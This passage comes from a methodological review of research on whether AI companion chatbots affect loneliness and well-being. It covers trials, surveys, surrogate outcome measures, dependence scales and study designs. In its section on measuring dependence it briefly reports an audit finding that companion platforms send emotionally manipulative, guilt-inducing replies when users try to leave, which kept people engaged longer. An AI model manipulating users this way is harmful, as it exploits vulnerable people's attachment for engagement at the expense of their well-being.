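This doesn't show that noise caused their result, but a harm that appears only on the cruder of two measures needs to be confirmed with a better one.

It is also unclear what "social use" includes. Asking a chatbot how to approach an estranged brother may lead to more human contact, while chatting to it every evening may lead to less. An experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, described in the Association for Psychological Science's article, provides some evidence for the first possibility. People thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have, then half prepared for it with an AI and half talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. A year-long survey that counts both kinds of use together could show a small average harm even if some users benefit.

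### Choosing how long to chat

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks in one of nine conditions. Each condition combined a way of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). In the October 2025 revision of their paper, none of these conditions had a significant effect on the outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

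The null result is the more secure of the two findings because it comes from random assignment. With about 327 people for each way of communicating, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.15 standard deviations, so large differences between text and voice over a month are unlikely. As in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, everyone used a chatbot, so the comparison does not test the effect of using one at all.

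The finding about heavy use is only a correlation, although it comes from a randomised trial. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type or speak, but participants chose how long to talk each day. A participant whose flatmate moved out in the second week might have talked to the chatbot more because her evenings were empty, and might also have ended the month lonelier. Random assignment makes such events about equally common in the typing and speaking groups, but they can still be much more common among heavy users than light ones.

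Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't solve this problem, because the flatmate moved out after that measurement. Average use over the month also includes use after the user became lonely, which can't have caused her to become lonely. Researchers would have to randomise the amount of use to test the effect of heavy use.

Usage was also low, with even the heaviest user averaging less than 28 minutes a day. It seems more likely that lonely people talked for a few extra minutes than that those minutes made them much lonelier, although the data can't rule out a small effect.

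### How the first version differed

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported more complicated results. MIT Media Lab, where most of the researchers worked, said in a public summary that voice use was associated with better well-being when it was brief and worse outcomes when people used it for a long time each day. It also said that personal and non-personal conversations had different effects. The revised version reports no significant effect of either voice or conversation type.

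The earlier findings about voice partly depended on how long people had used it. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, report the same trial alongside an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use. They say voice was associated with better emotional well-being "when controlling for usage duration". Controlling for duration can undo the benefit of random assignment, because people choose how long to use the chatbot after they learn which version they have.

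Suppose talking is easier than typing, so that an ordinary person speaks to the chatbot for ten minutes a day but types for only five. Someone who types for ten minutes is unusually keen, perhaps because she is lonely. Researchers who compare people who spent ten minutes a day on each are therefore comparing ordinary voice users to lonelier text users, and voice will look better even if it makes no difference. This may not be why the conclusions changed, but it is a good reason to prefer the plain comparison between the assigned groups.

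The press had already covered the first version. Fortune (2025) opened its article by claiming that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier". The abstract it quoted reported only that higher daily use "correlated with" more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less socialising. The correlation remained in the revised version, but Fortune's suggestion that ChatGPT might cause the loneliness went beyond both versions.

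### Heavy users in ChatGPT's own records

In the other half of their paper, Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in over 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Each classifier is a language model prompted to answer a question, such as whether the user seems lonely or whether the chatbot has used a pet name. To protect users' privacy, nobody read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the answers.

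The researchers compared two groups of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for speaking with ChatGPT in real time. "Power users" were people who ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages sent on at least one day, and they stayed in the group from then on. The control users were a random sample of everyone who used the feature. Power users' conversations contained more emotional cues, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

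Heavy-use data can help show where to look for harm that an average would hide. But when a person expresses loneliness to a chatbot, the conversation doesn't show whether the chatbot made them lonely or they were already lonely and used it to talk about that.

The researchers also offered both groups a short survey and received 4,076 replies. The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The similarity may partly reflect who replied. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. People who used ChatGPT mainly by voice on their phones may never have seen the survey.

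### Character.AI users who want company

Many people use general assistants for work, so surveys of companion app users can be more informative about companionship. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026, and *The Rise of AI Companions* is an earlier version of it.

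People who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots had lower well-being than other users (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The link was stronger among those who used chatbots intensively or disclosed more about themselves. Across all users, however, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being, so the data don't fit a simple rule that more use is worse.

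The seven items that measure intensity include how long people chat each day, but also whether they are proud to tell others about their chatbots and whether they would be sorry to lose them. Someone who is proud of a hobby may well be happier than someone who hides it. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the study's 2026 supplement, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, reports substantively identical results when the researchers separated behaviour from attitudes.

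The coefficient for "companionship" is harder to interpret than it looks. Only 11.8% of participants, or about 133 people, chose companionship as their main reason. Yet 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", including nearly half of those who had given a different main reason. The comparison is therefore partly between people who say they come for company and people who have similar relationships but say they come for fun. The first group may be lonelier because lonely people are more aware of wanting company.

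Zhang and colleagues asked about use and well-being only once, and their well-being questionnaire includes loneliness, social support and belonging. A person with few friends would score low on it before opening the app. The survey can't distinguish that person from someone whose friendships suffered because of the app.

Stanford University's public summary, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, is worded less carefully than the paper. It states that users with limited social networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots", but a single survey can't show whether the loneliness came before or after the chatbot use. The paper also found no evidence that the link between companionship use and well-being depended on the size of people's networks.

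Chat histories might have helped, but only 237 people shared theirs, and they were not typical. According to a table in the supplement, people with lower well-being and less intensive use were more likely to share, although the accompanying text describes the sharers as more intensive users. The researchers used a statistical model to correct for who shared, but the correction is only as reliable as the model's assumptions about why people shared.

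### What agreement between the studies adds

These results are mixed. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (2026) cites a large study of Japanese adults in which AI companion users had higher well-being, and the link was strongest among the loneliest. Confounding can produce favourable associations too, since people with the energy to try a new app may already be doing better than equally lonely people who don't.

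Still, some of the unfavourable findings agree. Both ChatGPT and Character.AI users show a link between some kinds of heavy use and feeling worse, which makes chance or the peculiarities of one app less likely explanations. But there is less independent evidence than the number of papers suggests, because Fang and colleagues and Phang and colleagues report the same trial, and the two versions of the Character.AI study describe the same survey.

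Surveys that share a bias can agree and still be wrong. If bereavement, illness or unemployment adds a false effect of 0.10 SD to every survey, ten surveys will all find that effect, and a meta-analysis will give it a narrow confidence interval. Temperament can also bias every survey, since someone prone to worry may seek more reassurance from a chatbot and report more loneliness on any questionnaire. Free time can too, because people without a job or a partner have more hours to chat and fewer people around them.

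Recovery can also make chatbots look worse than they are. Someone who talks to a companion through a bad winter, feels better and stops will count as a non-user in the spring, while someone it did not help may still be using it. Current users will then include fewer of the people who benefited, so comparing them with non-users will understate the benefit or even make it look like harm.

Agreement is more valuable when the studies have different weaknesses. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) did not depend on people filling in questionnaires. It followed Reddit users for a year before and a year after they first mentioned using a companion, and compared them with similar users:

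estimated effect = (users after − users before) − (similar people after − similar people before)

Subtracting the earlier posts removes lasting differences between the groups, such as a habit of writing gloomily. After people first mentioned a companion, they wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts, but they also expressed more emotion and wrote more about other people. They wrote more about grief as well. Companions may lead people to express grief, or some people may have turned to a companion after a death. The before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations, because in the second case the loss would have come at about the same time as the chatbot.

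The study by Zhao and colleagues is the more useful comparison because the researchers randomly assigned people to take a two-week break from AI. Its results also suggested that less AI use goes with less loneliness. Its weaknesses, such as unequal dropout, differ from those of the surveys, so it supports their findings more than another survey would. But most participants used ChatGPT for work, so it is unclear whether the result applies to companionship.

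The size of an association also affects how easily an overlooked event could explain it. In the bereavement example, an event that had affected 21% of users and 6% of non-users produced a false gap of 3 points. To produce a gap of 12 points, an event with the same effect on loneliness would have to be 60 percentage points more common among users. Researchers who asked about people's lives would find it hard to miss something that common. An overlooked event could much more easily explain a small association that remains after adjusting for earlier loneliness, and a small effect is also what a companion would most plausibly have over four months.

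## Outcome measures that could reveal lasting harm or benefit

Folk and Dunn found that chatbot use predicted later loneliness on one measure but not on another, so the choice of measure can determine whether a companion looks harmful. The choice is harder in short trials because researchers must rely on a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used in place of the later outcome that matters. A four-week trial, for example, can't measure effects in someone's third year of use. Medical researchers have used surrogates for decades, and relying on them has sometimes led to patients' deaths.

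### Irregular heartbeats and deaths

Some people have frequent irregular heartbeats after surviving a heart attack. *Preliminary report* (1989), an early publication from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), explains that these survivors were more likely to die suddenly, but nobody knew whether drugs that suppressed the irregular beats would prevent deaths. CAST enrolled patients who had at least six such beats an hour and few or no symptoms.

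The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. The 1991 results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, cover an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
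| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Judged only by irregular heartbeats, the treatment would have looked like a success, because the drugs had suppressed them in every patient in the trial. Irregular beats were a warning sign, but the drugs also harmed the heart in some other way, which the researchers could not identify.

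### When an early measure can stand in for a later one

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. An early measure deserves to be called a surrogate only if testing whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the final outcome. This leads to a condition: once researchers know the surrogate, knowing who received the treatment must tell them nothing more about the final outcome. In symbols,

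f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

where T is the final outcome, S is the surrogate, Z is the treatment and f is the probability distribution. Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, lists this alongside three simpler requirements: the treatment affects the final outcome, the treatment affects the surrogate, and the surrogate is related to the final outcome. Irregular heartbeats met all three, which shows how little they guarantee.

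Mood after a session could fail in the same way. Suppose one group chats with a companion every day, another plays word games, and loneliness two years later follows this invented formula:

loneliness = 70 − 0.3 × mood after sessions − 2 × weekly conversations with friends

| | Mood after sessions | Weekly conversations with friends | Loneliness after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word games | 50 | 10 | 35 |
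| Chatbot | 60 | 8 | 36 |

The chatbot improves its users' mood by ten points, which makes them three points less lonely. It also reduces their conversations by two a week, which makes them four points lonelier. A word-game player who has the same mood as a typical chatbot user, 60, but still has ten conversations a week ends up with a loneliness score of 32, four points lower than the chatbot user's. Because knowing which group they were in helps to predict their loneliness even when their moods are the same, mood fails Prentice's condition. Mood would also fail if a chatbot gave people confidence without cheering them up, and a trial that measured only mood would then miss the benefit.

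Molenberghs (2002) notes that the condition is also not straightforward to verify, and that Prentice's criteria match his definition exactly only for yes-or-no outcomes. To check it, researchers need at least one trial long enough to record the final outcome, and surrogates are meant to make such trials unnecessary. Even then, researchers can't randomly assign people's moods, so other differences between people can distort the comparison. A surrogate that works for one treatment may also fail for another that acts through a different mechanism. Even if better mood during therapy predicted lasting recovery, better mood after talking to Replika might not.

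### Combining several early measures

In the word-game example, mood and conversations together would satisfy the condition, because they cover both routes by which the chatbot affects loneliness. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed this idea into the surrogate index. Researchers take a dataset that follows people for years and use it to predict the final outcome from several early measures. They then apply the same prediction to everyone in a short trial:

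estimated long-run effect = average prediction for treated group − average prediction for control group

Suppose a long study showed that the best prediction of loneliness after two years was

30 + 0.5 × loneliness at one month − 1 × weekly conversations with friends

In a one-month trial, the chatbot group averages 44 for loneliness and has eight conversations a week, while the control group averages 48 and has ten. Both groups are predicted to average 44 for loneliness after two years, so the four-point benefit at one month is not expected to last.

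Athey and her colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California and found that eighteen months of employment records would have been enough to estimate its effect on employment over nine years. This was a favourable case because the early and late outcomes were both employment.

The method assumes that the short trial assigned people randomly, that the early measures together meet Prentice's condition, and that they predict the later outcome equally well in both datasets. The last assumption is a particular problem for AI companions because long-running studies of friendship and loneliness mostly predate them. A person who scored low on loneliness in 2005 probably had friends, whereas someone with the same score today may have a chatbot, and the two may fare differently when they fall ill or move house.

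No long-run companion dataset yet supports an index of this kind. Folk and Dunn's surveys and *Living with AI Companions* come closest, but both cover only about a year and lost many participants. Early-childhood research is also discouraging, since effects on skills at the end of a programme only weakly predicted effects in adulthood. For now, researchers have to choose measures that are valuable in themselves and cover the most likely routes to later harm or benefit.

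### Ten candidates

| Measure | How soon it can change | Who or what could check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mood after a session | Minutes | Chat logs, weakly |
| Loneliness | Days to months | Close friends, weakly |
| Depression and anxiety | Weeks | A clinical interview |
| Time with people | Days | Phone data, companions' diaries |
| Social network | Months to years | The friends themselves |
| Conflict and social skills | Months | Partners, observers |
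| Dependence | Weeks to months | Usage logs |
| Sleep | Days | Wearable devices, times of chats |
| School or work | A term or longer | Exam results, attendance records |
| Crisis events | Any time, but rarely | Hospital records |

Mood ratings after a session measure relief, which is valuable in itself. But they are the measure most susceptible to novelty effects and to participants' guesses about what the researchers want. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describes the benefit in his team's week-long study as "acute rather than durable relief".

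Loneliness scales come closer to measuring lasting harm or benefit, provided that people answer at an ordinary moment and not straight after a chat. But users may count the chatbot as company. A Replika user might disagree with "I am no longer close to anyone" because of Replika. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of student Replika users in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% also felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. If a questionnaire about support doesn't separate people from software, the score can rise while human support falls. Researchers could ask participants to answer about people only, then ask about chatbots separately. They should report both results, since a reduction in loneliness is real even when it comes from a chatbot.

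The standard questionnaires for depression (PHQ-9) and anxiety (GAD-7) cover the previous two weeks. One pleasant chat should therefore change these scores less than it changes a mood rating, but at the end of a one-week trial, half of the two weeks falls before people started using the chatbot. Many volunteers start with few symptoms and have little room to improve. Months of describing feelings to a chatbot might make people better at noticing symptoms, which would raise their scores even if their symptoms hadn't worsened. An interviewer who doesn't know which group a person is in could check whether the symptoms had worsened.

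Time spent with people is the most direct measure of whether AI companions displace human contact, and it can change within days. People can report yesterday's contact more accurately than a typical week's, which they have to estimate. Phones can record calls and show whether someone left home, but location data can't distinguish dinner with friends at a restaurant from dinner there alone. More time with people also isn't always better, for example when it is spent with difficult relatives.

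Researchers can measure a participant's social network by asking whom they have confided in over the past six months and how close they feel to each person. They need a separate list for chatbots. According to De Freitas, Replika users in one study felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships. A companion could rise in such a ranking because the user has grown fond of it or because friends have drifted away, so researchers need participants to rate each friend every time they are surveyed. Researchers could also ask some of those friends whom they confide in, because a friend who no longer names the participant may reveal a change that the participant has missed.

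Conflict and social skills are harder to measure by questionnaire. Someone who rehearses with a chatbot may feel more skilful without being so, and a couple may argue less because they are getting on better or because they hardly talk. Studies would be more convincing if they recorded a ten-minute conversation with a stranger, or a disagreement with a partner, and had raters score it without knowing who used a chatbot. The raters should use an established scoring system, because tests that researchers design for their own studies tend to favour the treatment.

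Sleep can suffer quickly if people chat late into the night. Message times show when someone was awake, and a wearable device can estimate how long they slept. But insomnia can also lead people to chat late at night, so researchers need to compare randomly assigned groups.

At school or work, attendance records are useful and fairly hard to distort. Homework marks are a poor measure because a general-purpose AI assistant may have done the work. Supervised exams avoid that problem, but they take place at most a few times a year and their results depend on many things besides companionship.

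Crisis events, such as suicide attempts and emergency psychiatric admissions, matter more than anything else in the table, but even a trial with several hundred people may record none. User surveys are not a substitute. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped to stop them from killing themselves. These reports should be taken seriously, but a survey of current users can't include anyone who died, and without a control group nobody can estimate how many would have survived anyway. Chat logs are also hard to interpret, because people who mention suicidal thoughts more often may be in more distress or may feel more able to disclose them.

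### Measuring dependence

Hours of use are a poor measure of dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that two people may use a chatbot equally often, one for casual enjoyment and the other to cope. The product's design may also account for some of the hours. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotionally manipulative replies when people tried to leave, such as making them feel guilty. In an experiment with the general public, such replies kept people engaged for longer.

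Questionnaires can come closer to measuring lasting harm or benefit, but researchers disagree about what to ask. According to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, many studies treat such use as an addiction, although there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. Some apply psychiatric criteria for behavioural addictions, and others adapt criteria for problematic use of the internet, social media or games. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines three common addiction criteria: salience (an activity dominates someone's thinking and behaviour), tolerance (they need more of it to get the same effect) and withdrawal (they feel bad when it stops).

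A woman who has just fallen in love could meet all three. She thinks about her partner constantly, wants more and more of his company and is miserable when he travels. A translator who can't meet her deadlines without ChatGPT would also be upset to lose it, even with no emotional attachment to it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some of the home-made scales may not distinguish emotional dependence from functional dependence like hers.

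Research on older technologies has had the same problem. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) questions adding up criteria borrowed from substance addiction to get a single score. In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) similarly doubt that “ChatGPT addiction” is a sound concept.

A critical narrative review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, applied stricter definitions. Dolan reports that the team required evidence of four functions before calling a bond an attachment:

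- the person wants to stay close to the attachment figure;
- they turn to it for comfort when distressed (a safe haven);
- it gives them the confidence to explore and try things (a secure base);
- separation from it distresses them.

One review covered 12 original studies of robots and chatbots from 2010 to 2025, two of them preprints. It classed use as problematic only if a person lost control of it, let it crowd out other priorities or continued despite real harm. People in the studies formed meaningful connections, but the evidence was not enough to show attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

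That is a judgment about the studies and does not settle what users experienced. A study could not have found a secure base without measuring whether a chatbot gave people confidence. The review is also small, and nobody can repeat it exactly because the records of the original search did not survive. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) rated the evidence similarly low, classing 16 of 22 empirical studies as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate. Yan also worked alone and without complete search records.

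De Freitas argues the opposite, that users of AI companions already show all four signs of attachment. For closeness, he cites interviews with 14 Replika users, some of whom kept the app open while they worked. For separation distress, he cites Reddit posts that expressed more sadness and showed more signs of poor mental health after Replika removed erotic roleplay. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. For a safe haven, he cites the short-term relief from loneliness. He concedes that the evidence for a secure base is the most tentative.

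The two sides disagree mainly about how strong the evidence from each sign must be. Keeping an app open all day could reflect a wish for closeness or an ordinary habit. People also predict their own grief imperfectly. Because De Freitas takes the four signs from different studies, it is unclear how many users show all of them. His evidence on separation distress, though, is hard to dismiss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens the reactions to Replika's change to withdrawal, but notes that they may not amount to a diagnosable condition. Grief after a loss is evidence that something mattered to a person, but it isn't evidence that they were ill beforehand.

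Accounts from users who consider themselves addicted also challenge the sceptics. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws on such accounts to distinguish escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", or endless questioning. Someone who has repeatedly tried and failed to stop shows the loss of control that Impram and Szabo's definition requires. These accounts can show that such loss of control happens, but not how often, because people who feel addicted are the most likely to describe it.

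To judge safety, researchers need to separate affection from harm, which they can do without settling whether the bond is a true attachment. The AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in five studies with 1,259 people, is a useful start. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* reports that the scale's 15 items distinguish emotional closeness from social substitution (using AI in place of human contact) and from moral regard for the AI. Someone who scores high on closeness could still have a good life, but a high substitution score is a reason to check whether the person is seeing less of their friends.

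Even a well-designed scale may partly measure the person who fills it in. Hwang and colleagues asked 110 companion users to chat once a week for four weeks with a generic chatbot. From the third week, users' perceptions of the chatbot and of their own companions began to converge. People may bond quickly with any chatbot, or they may bring the same attitudes and rating habits to each one. Attachment is supposed to be to a particular figure, so a scale that produced similar scores for a chatbot someone had used for three weeks and a companion they had had for two years would be measuring something other than attachment.

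Loss of control is easier to check against behaviour. Researchers can ask people each Sunday how long they intend to chat in the coming week and compare the answer with the logs:

excess use = actual minutes − intended minutes

Someone who plans to use a chatbot for 300 minutes and does so is a heavy user but in control, while someone who planned only 60 and used 300 may need help, particularly if it happens every week and they wish it didn't. People could learn to give higher estimates, so researchers should also ask how much they would like to use the chatbot, and whether they have lost sleep, work or a relationship because of it.

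### Children

An adult who talks to a chatbot instead of friends may lose those friends, and a child may miss the practice needed to make them. AIBM (2025), a research institute concerned with boys and men, warns that companions could crowd out this practice among adolescents. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once and a third had chosen one over a person for a serious conversation. But 18% had used one to practise social interaction, so researchers should look for gains as well as losses.

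Younger children can't reliably fill in a loneliness questionnaire, and their parents are not neutral. A parent who bought an AI toy, or who gets a quiet half-hour from it, may see benefits that a teacher would not. Teachers who don't know which children have the toy are better judges. Children also improve at nearly everything as they grow, so the control group must be the same age as the children with the toy.

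To measure language development, researchers can test a child's vocabulary and record how often the child takes turns in conversation at home. They have to separate the toy's voice from human voices, because a toy that talks a lot could raise the number of words a child hears even as parents say less. They also need to retest children years later, because an early gain may fade, as it did after the Norwegian language programme.

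Researchers need to observe play directly. They can watch whether a child invents a story or follows the toy's suggestions, and whether the child can still agree on a game with another child when the toy is absent. To measure friendship, they can ask children which classmates they like to play with. A child named by fewer classmates over a school year may be losing friends, even if the parents have noticed nothing. Emotional regulation is the ability to calm down, wait and cope with frustration. A toy that soothes a crying child might teach this skill or replace it, so observers need to see how the child copes without the toy.

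Children may also misunderstand what they are talking to. Kitson (2026) reports in *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* that the psychologist Sherry Turkle bases her concern about this on interviews with parents whose children were convinced that a person was inside the phone or computer. Such interviews show that the belief occurs, but not how common or lasting it is. Small children also say that ordinary dolls are hungry, so a trial could give some children an AI toy and others an ordinary talking doll, ask both groups whether the toy has feelings, and repeat the question a year later.

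### A core set for adults

No trial can include everything without exhausting its participants, and extra questionnaires can themselves change people's answers. These six measures would cover the main routes to lasting harm or benefit:

- Loneliness on the full UCLA scale, at an ordinary moment, with chatbots excluded from "people". Most companion trials already measure loneliness, so this allows comparison with earlier results, and it is the best choice for the main outcome.
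- Time spent with other people yesterday, asked on several unannounced days. Displacement should show up here first, as should any extra socialising that a chatbot encourages.
- The names of people the participant confides in, every six months. The list changes slowly, but a lost friend is hard to replace and a new one is among the most lasting benefits a companion could bring.
- Depressive symptoms on the PHQ-9. A person can have company and still be ill, and doctors know how to interpret the scores. One question concerns thoughts of death or self-harm, so researchers must be ready to respond to the answers.
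- Excess use and the harm it causes, checked against logs. Closeness to the chatbot belongs in a separate score, so that fondness doesn't count as damage.
- Crisis events, from health records if participants agree. One trial will rarely have enough of them to compare groups, but reviewers can combine trials if every team records the same events in the same way.

Researchers can also measure mood after a session if they want to know how much relief people get during the study. Trials with young children would have to replace most of the listed measures with teachers' reports, classmates' choices and observations of play.

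## Study designs that could identify long-run effects

Even with good outcome measures, researchers can learn little about the effects of AI companions unless they compare groups of people who would otherwise have had similar outcomes. Random assignment is the best way to form such groups. Researchers can randomise who uses a companion, but they can also randomise invitations to use one, access to a feature, release dates or breaks from use.

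| Design | What researchers randomise | Whose effect they estimate | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long trial with several arms | A companion or an alternative | People willing to accept any arm | People drift between groups |
| Encouragement trial | An invitation | People it persuades | Needs a huge sample |
| Feature trial | Warmth, memory or prompts to return | People who use the product anyway | Can't show the effect of having a companion |
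| Staggered release | When a place gets the product | Residents of those places | The comparison ends once everyone has it |
| Older version kept for some | Whether users get updates | Existing users | Only the company can run it |
| Deactivation | How long users stop | Users willing to stop | Stopping is not the reverse of starting |

### A year with a companion

For a year-long trial, researchers could assign lonely adults who don't already use an AI companion to one of four groups: a chatbot, weekly calls from a volunteer, a pleasant solitary hobby, or life as usual. The trial could show that a chatbot is better than life as usual but worse than weekly calls. But each added group requires more participants. Four groups also allow six comparisons, so researchers should name the most important one in advance.

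Over a year, many participants will not stick to their assigned condition. Anyone in the usual-life group can download a free chatbot, and many in the chatbot group will lose interest, as most of Guingrich and Graziano's participants did once the payments stopped. Suppose 60% of the chatbot group and 20% of the usual-life group are using a chatbot in month twelve. If using one makes people 0.10 SD lonelier, the groups will differ by only about 0.04 SD (0.40 × 0.10). Researchers can't fix this by dropping people who switched from the analysis, because those who give up on a chatbot may be more sociable than those who keep it.

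The people who most want a companion may also refuse to join, since they have a three-in-four chance of getting something else.

### Inviting people instead of assigning them

In an encouragement trial, researchers let people decide whether to use an AI companion but randomise who is encouraged to try one. They might offer half of a large sample a free subscription and help setting it up, then survey everyone a year later.

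Suppose 50% of the invited group become regular users, compared with 20% of the others, and the invited group ends the year 0.03 SD lonelier. The invitation changed whether 30% of people used a companion, so those people must account for the whole difference:

effect on people persuaded = 0.03 ÷ (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.10 SD

This is the effect on people who use a companion only if invited. It may not apply to the 20% who would have used one anyway, and they may include the most attached users.

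The formula works only if the invitation affects loneliness solely through regular use. If a friendly message and a gift make people 0.01 SD less lonely by themselves, the companion's true effect is 0.13 SD (0.04 ÷ 0.30), not 0.10. The invitation could also turn some people into occasional users, and the formula would wrongly include any change in their loneliness in the effect on regular users. The formula also requires that the invitation not discourage anyone from using a companion.

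Dividing by 0.30 also magnifies chance errors. To be as precise as a trial in which everyone follows their assignment, an encouragement trial needs about eleven times as many people (1 ÷ 0.30²), or about 33,000 participants instead of 3,000.

### Changing one feature

Researchers can also give everyone a companion and randomise how it behaves, as Kirk and colleagues did with different levels of warmth. A company could do the same with memory, or with messages that prompt people to return. Nobody has to go without a chatbot, and the result applies directly to decisions that developers or regulators have to make. This design can't show whether people would be better off with no companion at all.

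A feature trial can give badly wrong results if researchers follow only the people who keep using the product. Suppose 40% of users would stay for a year with or without messages such as "I miss you", and they average 40 out of 100 for loneliness. The messages retain another 20%, who average 60. The users who stay then average 47 with the messages and 40 without them, even though the messages changed nobody's loneliness. Researchers therefore have to survey everyone they assigned to either group, including those who deleted the app months ago.

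### Release dates and older versions

A company that launches a companion city by city could randomise the order. Randomising cities rather than individuals lets researchers measure effects on people who never use the product. If a user stops ringing a friend, the friend probably lives nearby and is therefore in the same study group. But people in one city share the same job market and weather, so researchers need many cities to separate the companion's effects from those of local conditions.

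The late cities serve as a comparison group only until they get the product too. Suppose a companion makes people 0.05 SD lonelier during their first year of use and has no further effect. At the end of that year, the early cities are 0.05 SD lonelier than the late ones. A year later, the gap has closed because residents of the late cities have become lonelier too. A researcher could mistake this for fadeout, although residents of the early cities are still 0.05 SD lonelier than they would have been without the product.

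Facebook reached American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, and a 2022 study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. The order of the rollout wasn't random, so the researchers had to assume that students' mental health at early and late colleges would have changed in similar ways without Facebook. Facebook also had no news feed then, so the result may not apply to later versions.

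Even after a product is in wide use, a company can keep a random group of users on an older version. If it had 20 million users, keeping 1% on the older version would give a comparison group of 200,000. The company could then measure the combined effect of two years of changes, including the drift towards warmth that Kirk and colleagues measured in new models. The older version would still need every safety fix. Outsiders can't run such a study, and users who notice that they have the older version may leave.

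When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, many people protested that they had lost a friend. A company that can afford to keep an old model running for only some of the users who want it could assign access by lottery, then follow both those who keep the model and those who lose it.

### Taking the product away

The best models for deactivation experiments come from social media research. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) enrolled 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. All of them spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to give it up for $25 a week. The study randomly assigned 27% to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest for one week.

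The control group took a short break so that everyone would know the study was about giving up social media. This gave both groups similar reasons to guess what the researchers expected and to stay in the study. Zhao and colleagues copied the idea with their one-day control group. Because the control group in the earlier experiment took a week off, that experiment estimates only the effect of five additional weeks. If one week off has lasting benefits, the estimate excludes them.

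People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 SD more than the comparison group on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, enough to move the average person from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. The difference for Instagram was 0.041 SD, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 61 outcomes. For comparison, they cite an average effect of 0.27 SD for psychological interventions.

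These estimates may be slightly too low. Participants regained their Facebook accounts on 4 November, but the final survey ran from 4 to 18 November and asked how they had felt over the past four weeks. Someone who answered on the last day was describing two weeks without Facebook and two weeks with it. On the other hand, the six-week group earned $125 more, which could have made them slightly happier.

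Phone records showed that people who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. The Instagram result is therefore closer to the effect of swapping one app for another than to the effect of using the phone less. A companion trial would have the same problem if people who gave up Replika talked to ChatGPT about their troubles instead. Researchers would have to block the alternatives too, or accept that they were measuring the effect of switching chatbots.

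Allcott and colleagues also estimated effects from ordinary correlations in their data. These estimates differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions, so researchers can't just assume that surveys exaggerate harm and lower the estimates accordingly.

Six weeks was longer than any earlier social media experiment of this kind had required, but it is short compared with years of use. Researchers could ask companion users to stop for three months and then follow them for a year or more. Getting people to stay off companions for that long would be hard. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, only 81% of those who finished the two-week condition fully complied. Offering different people different payments would help recruit more attached users.

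### When a company changes the companion

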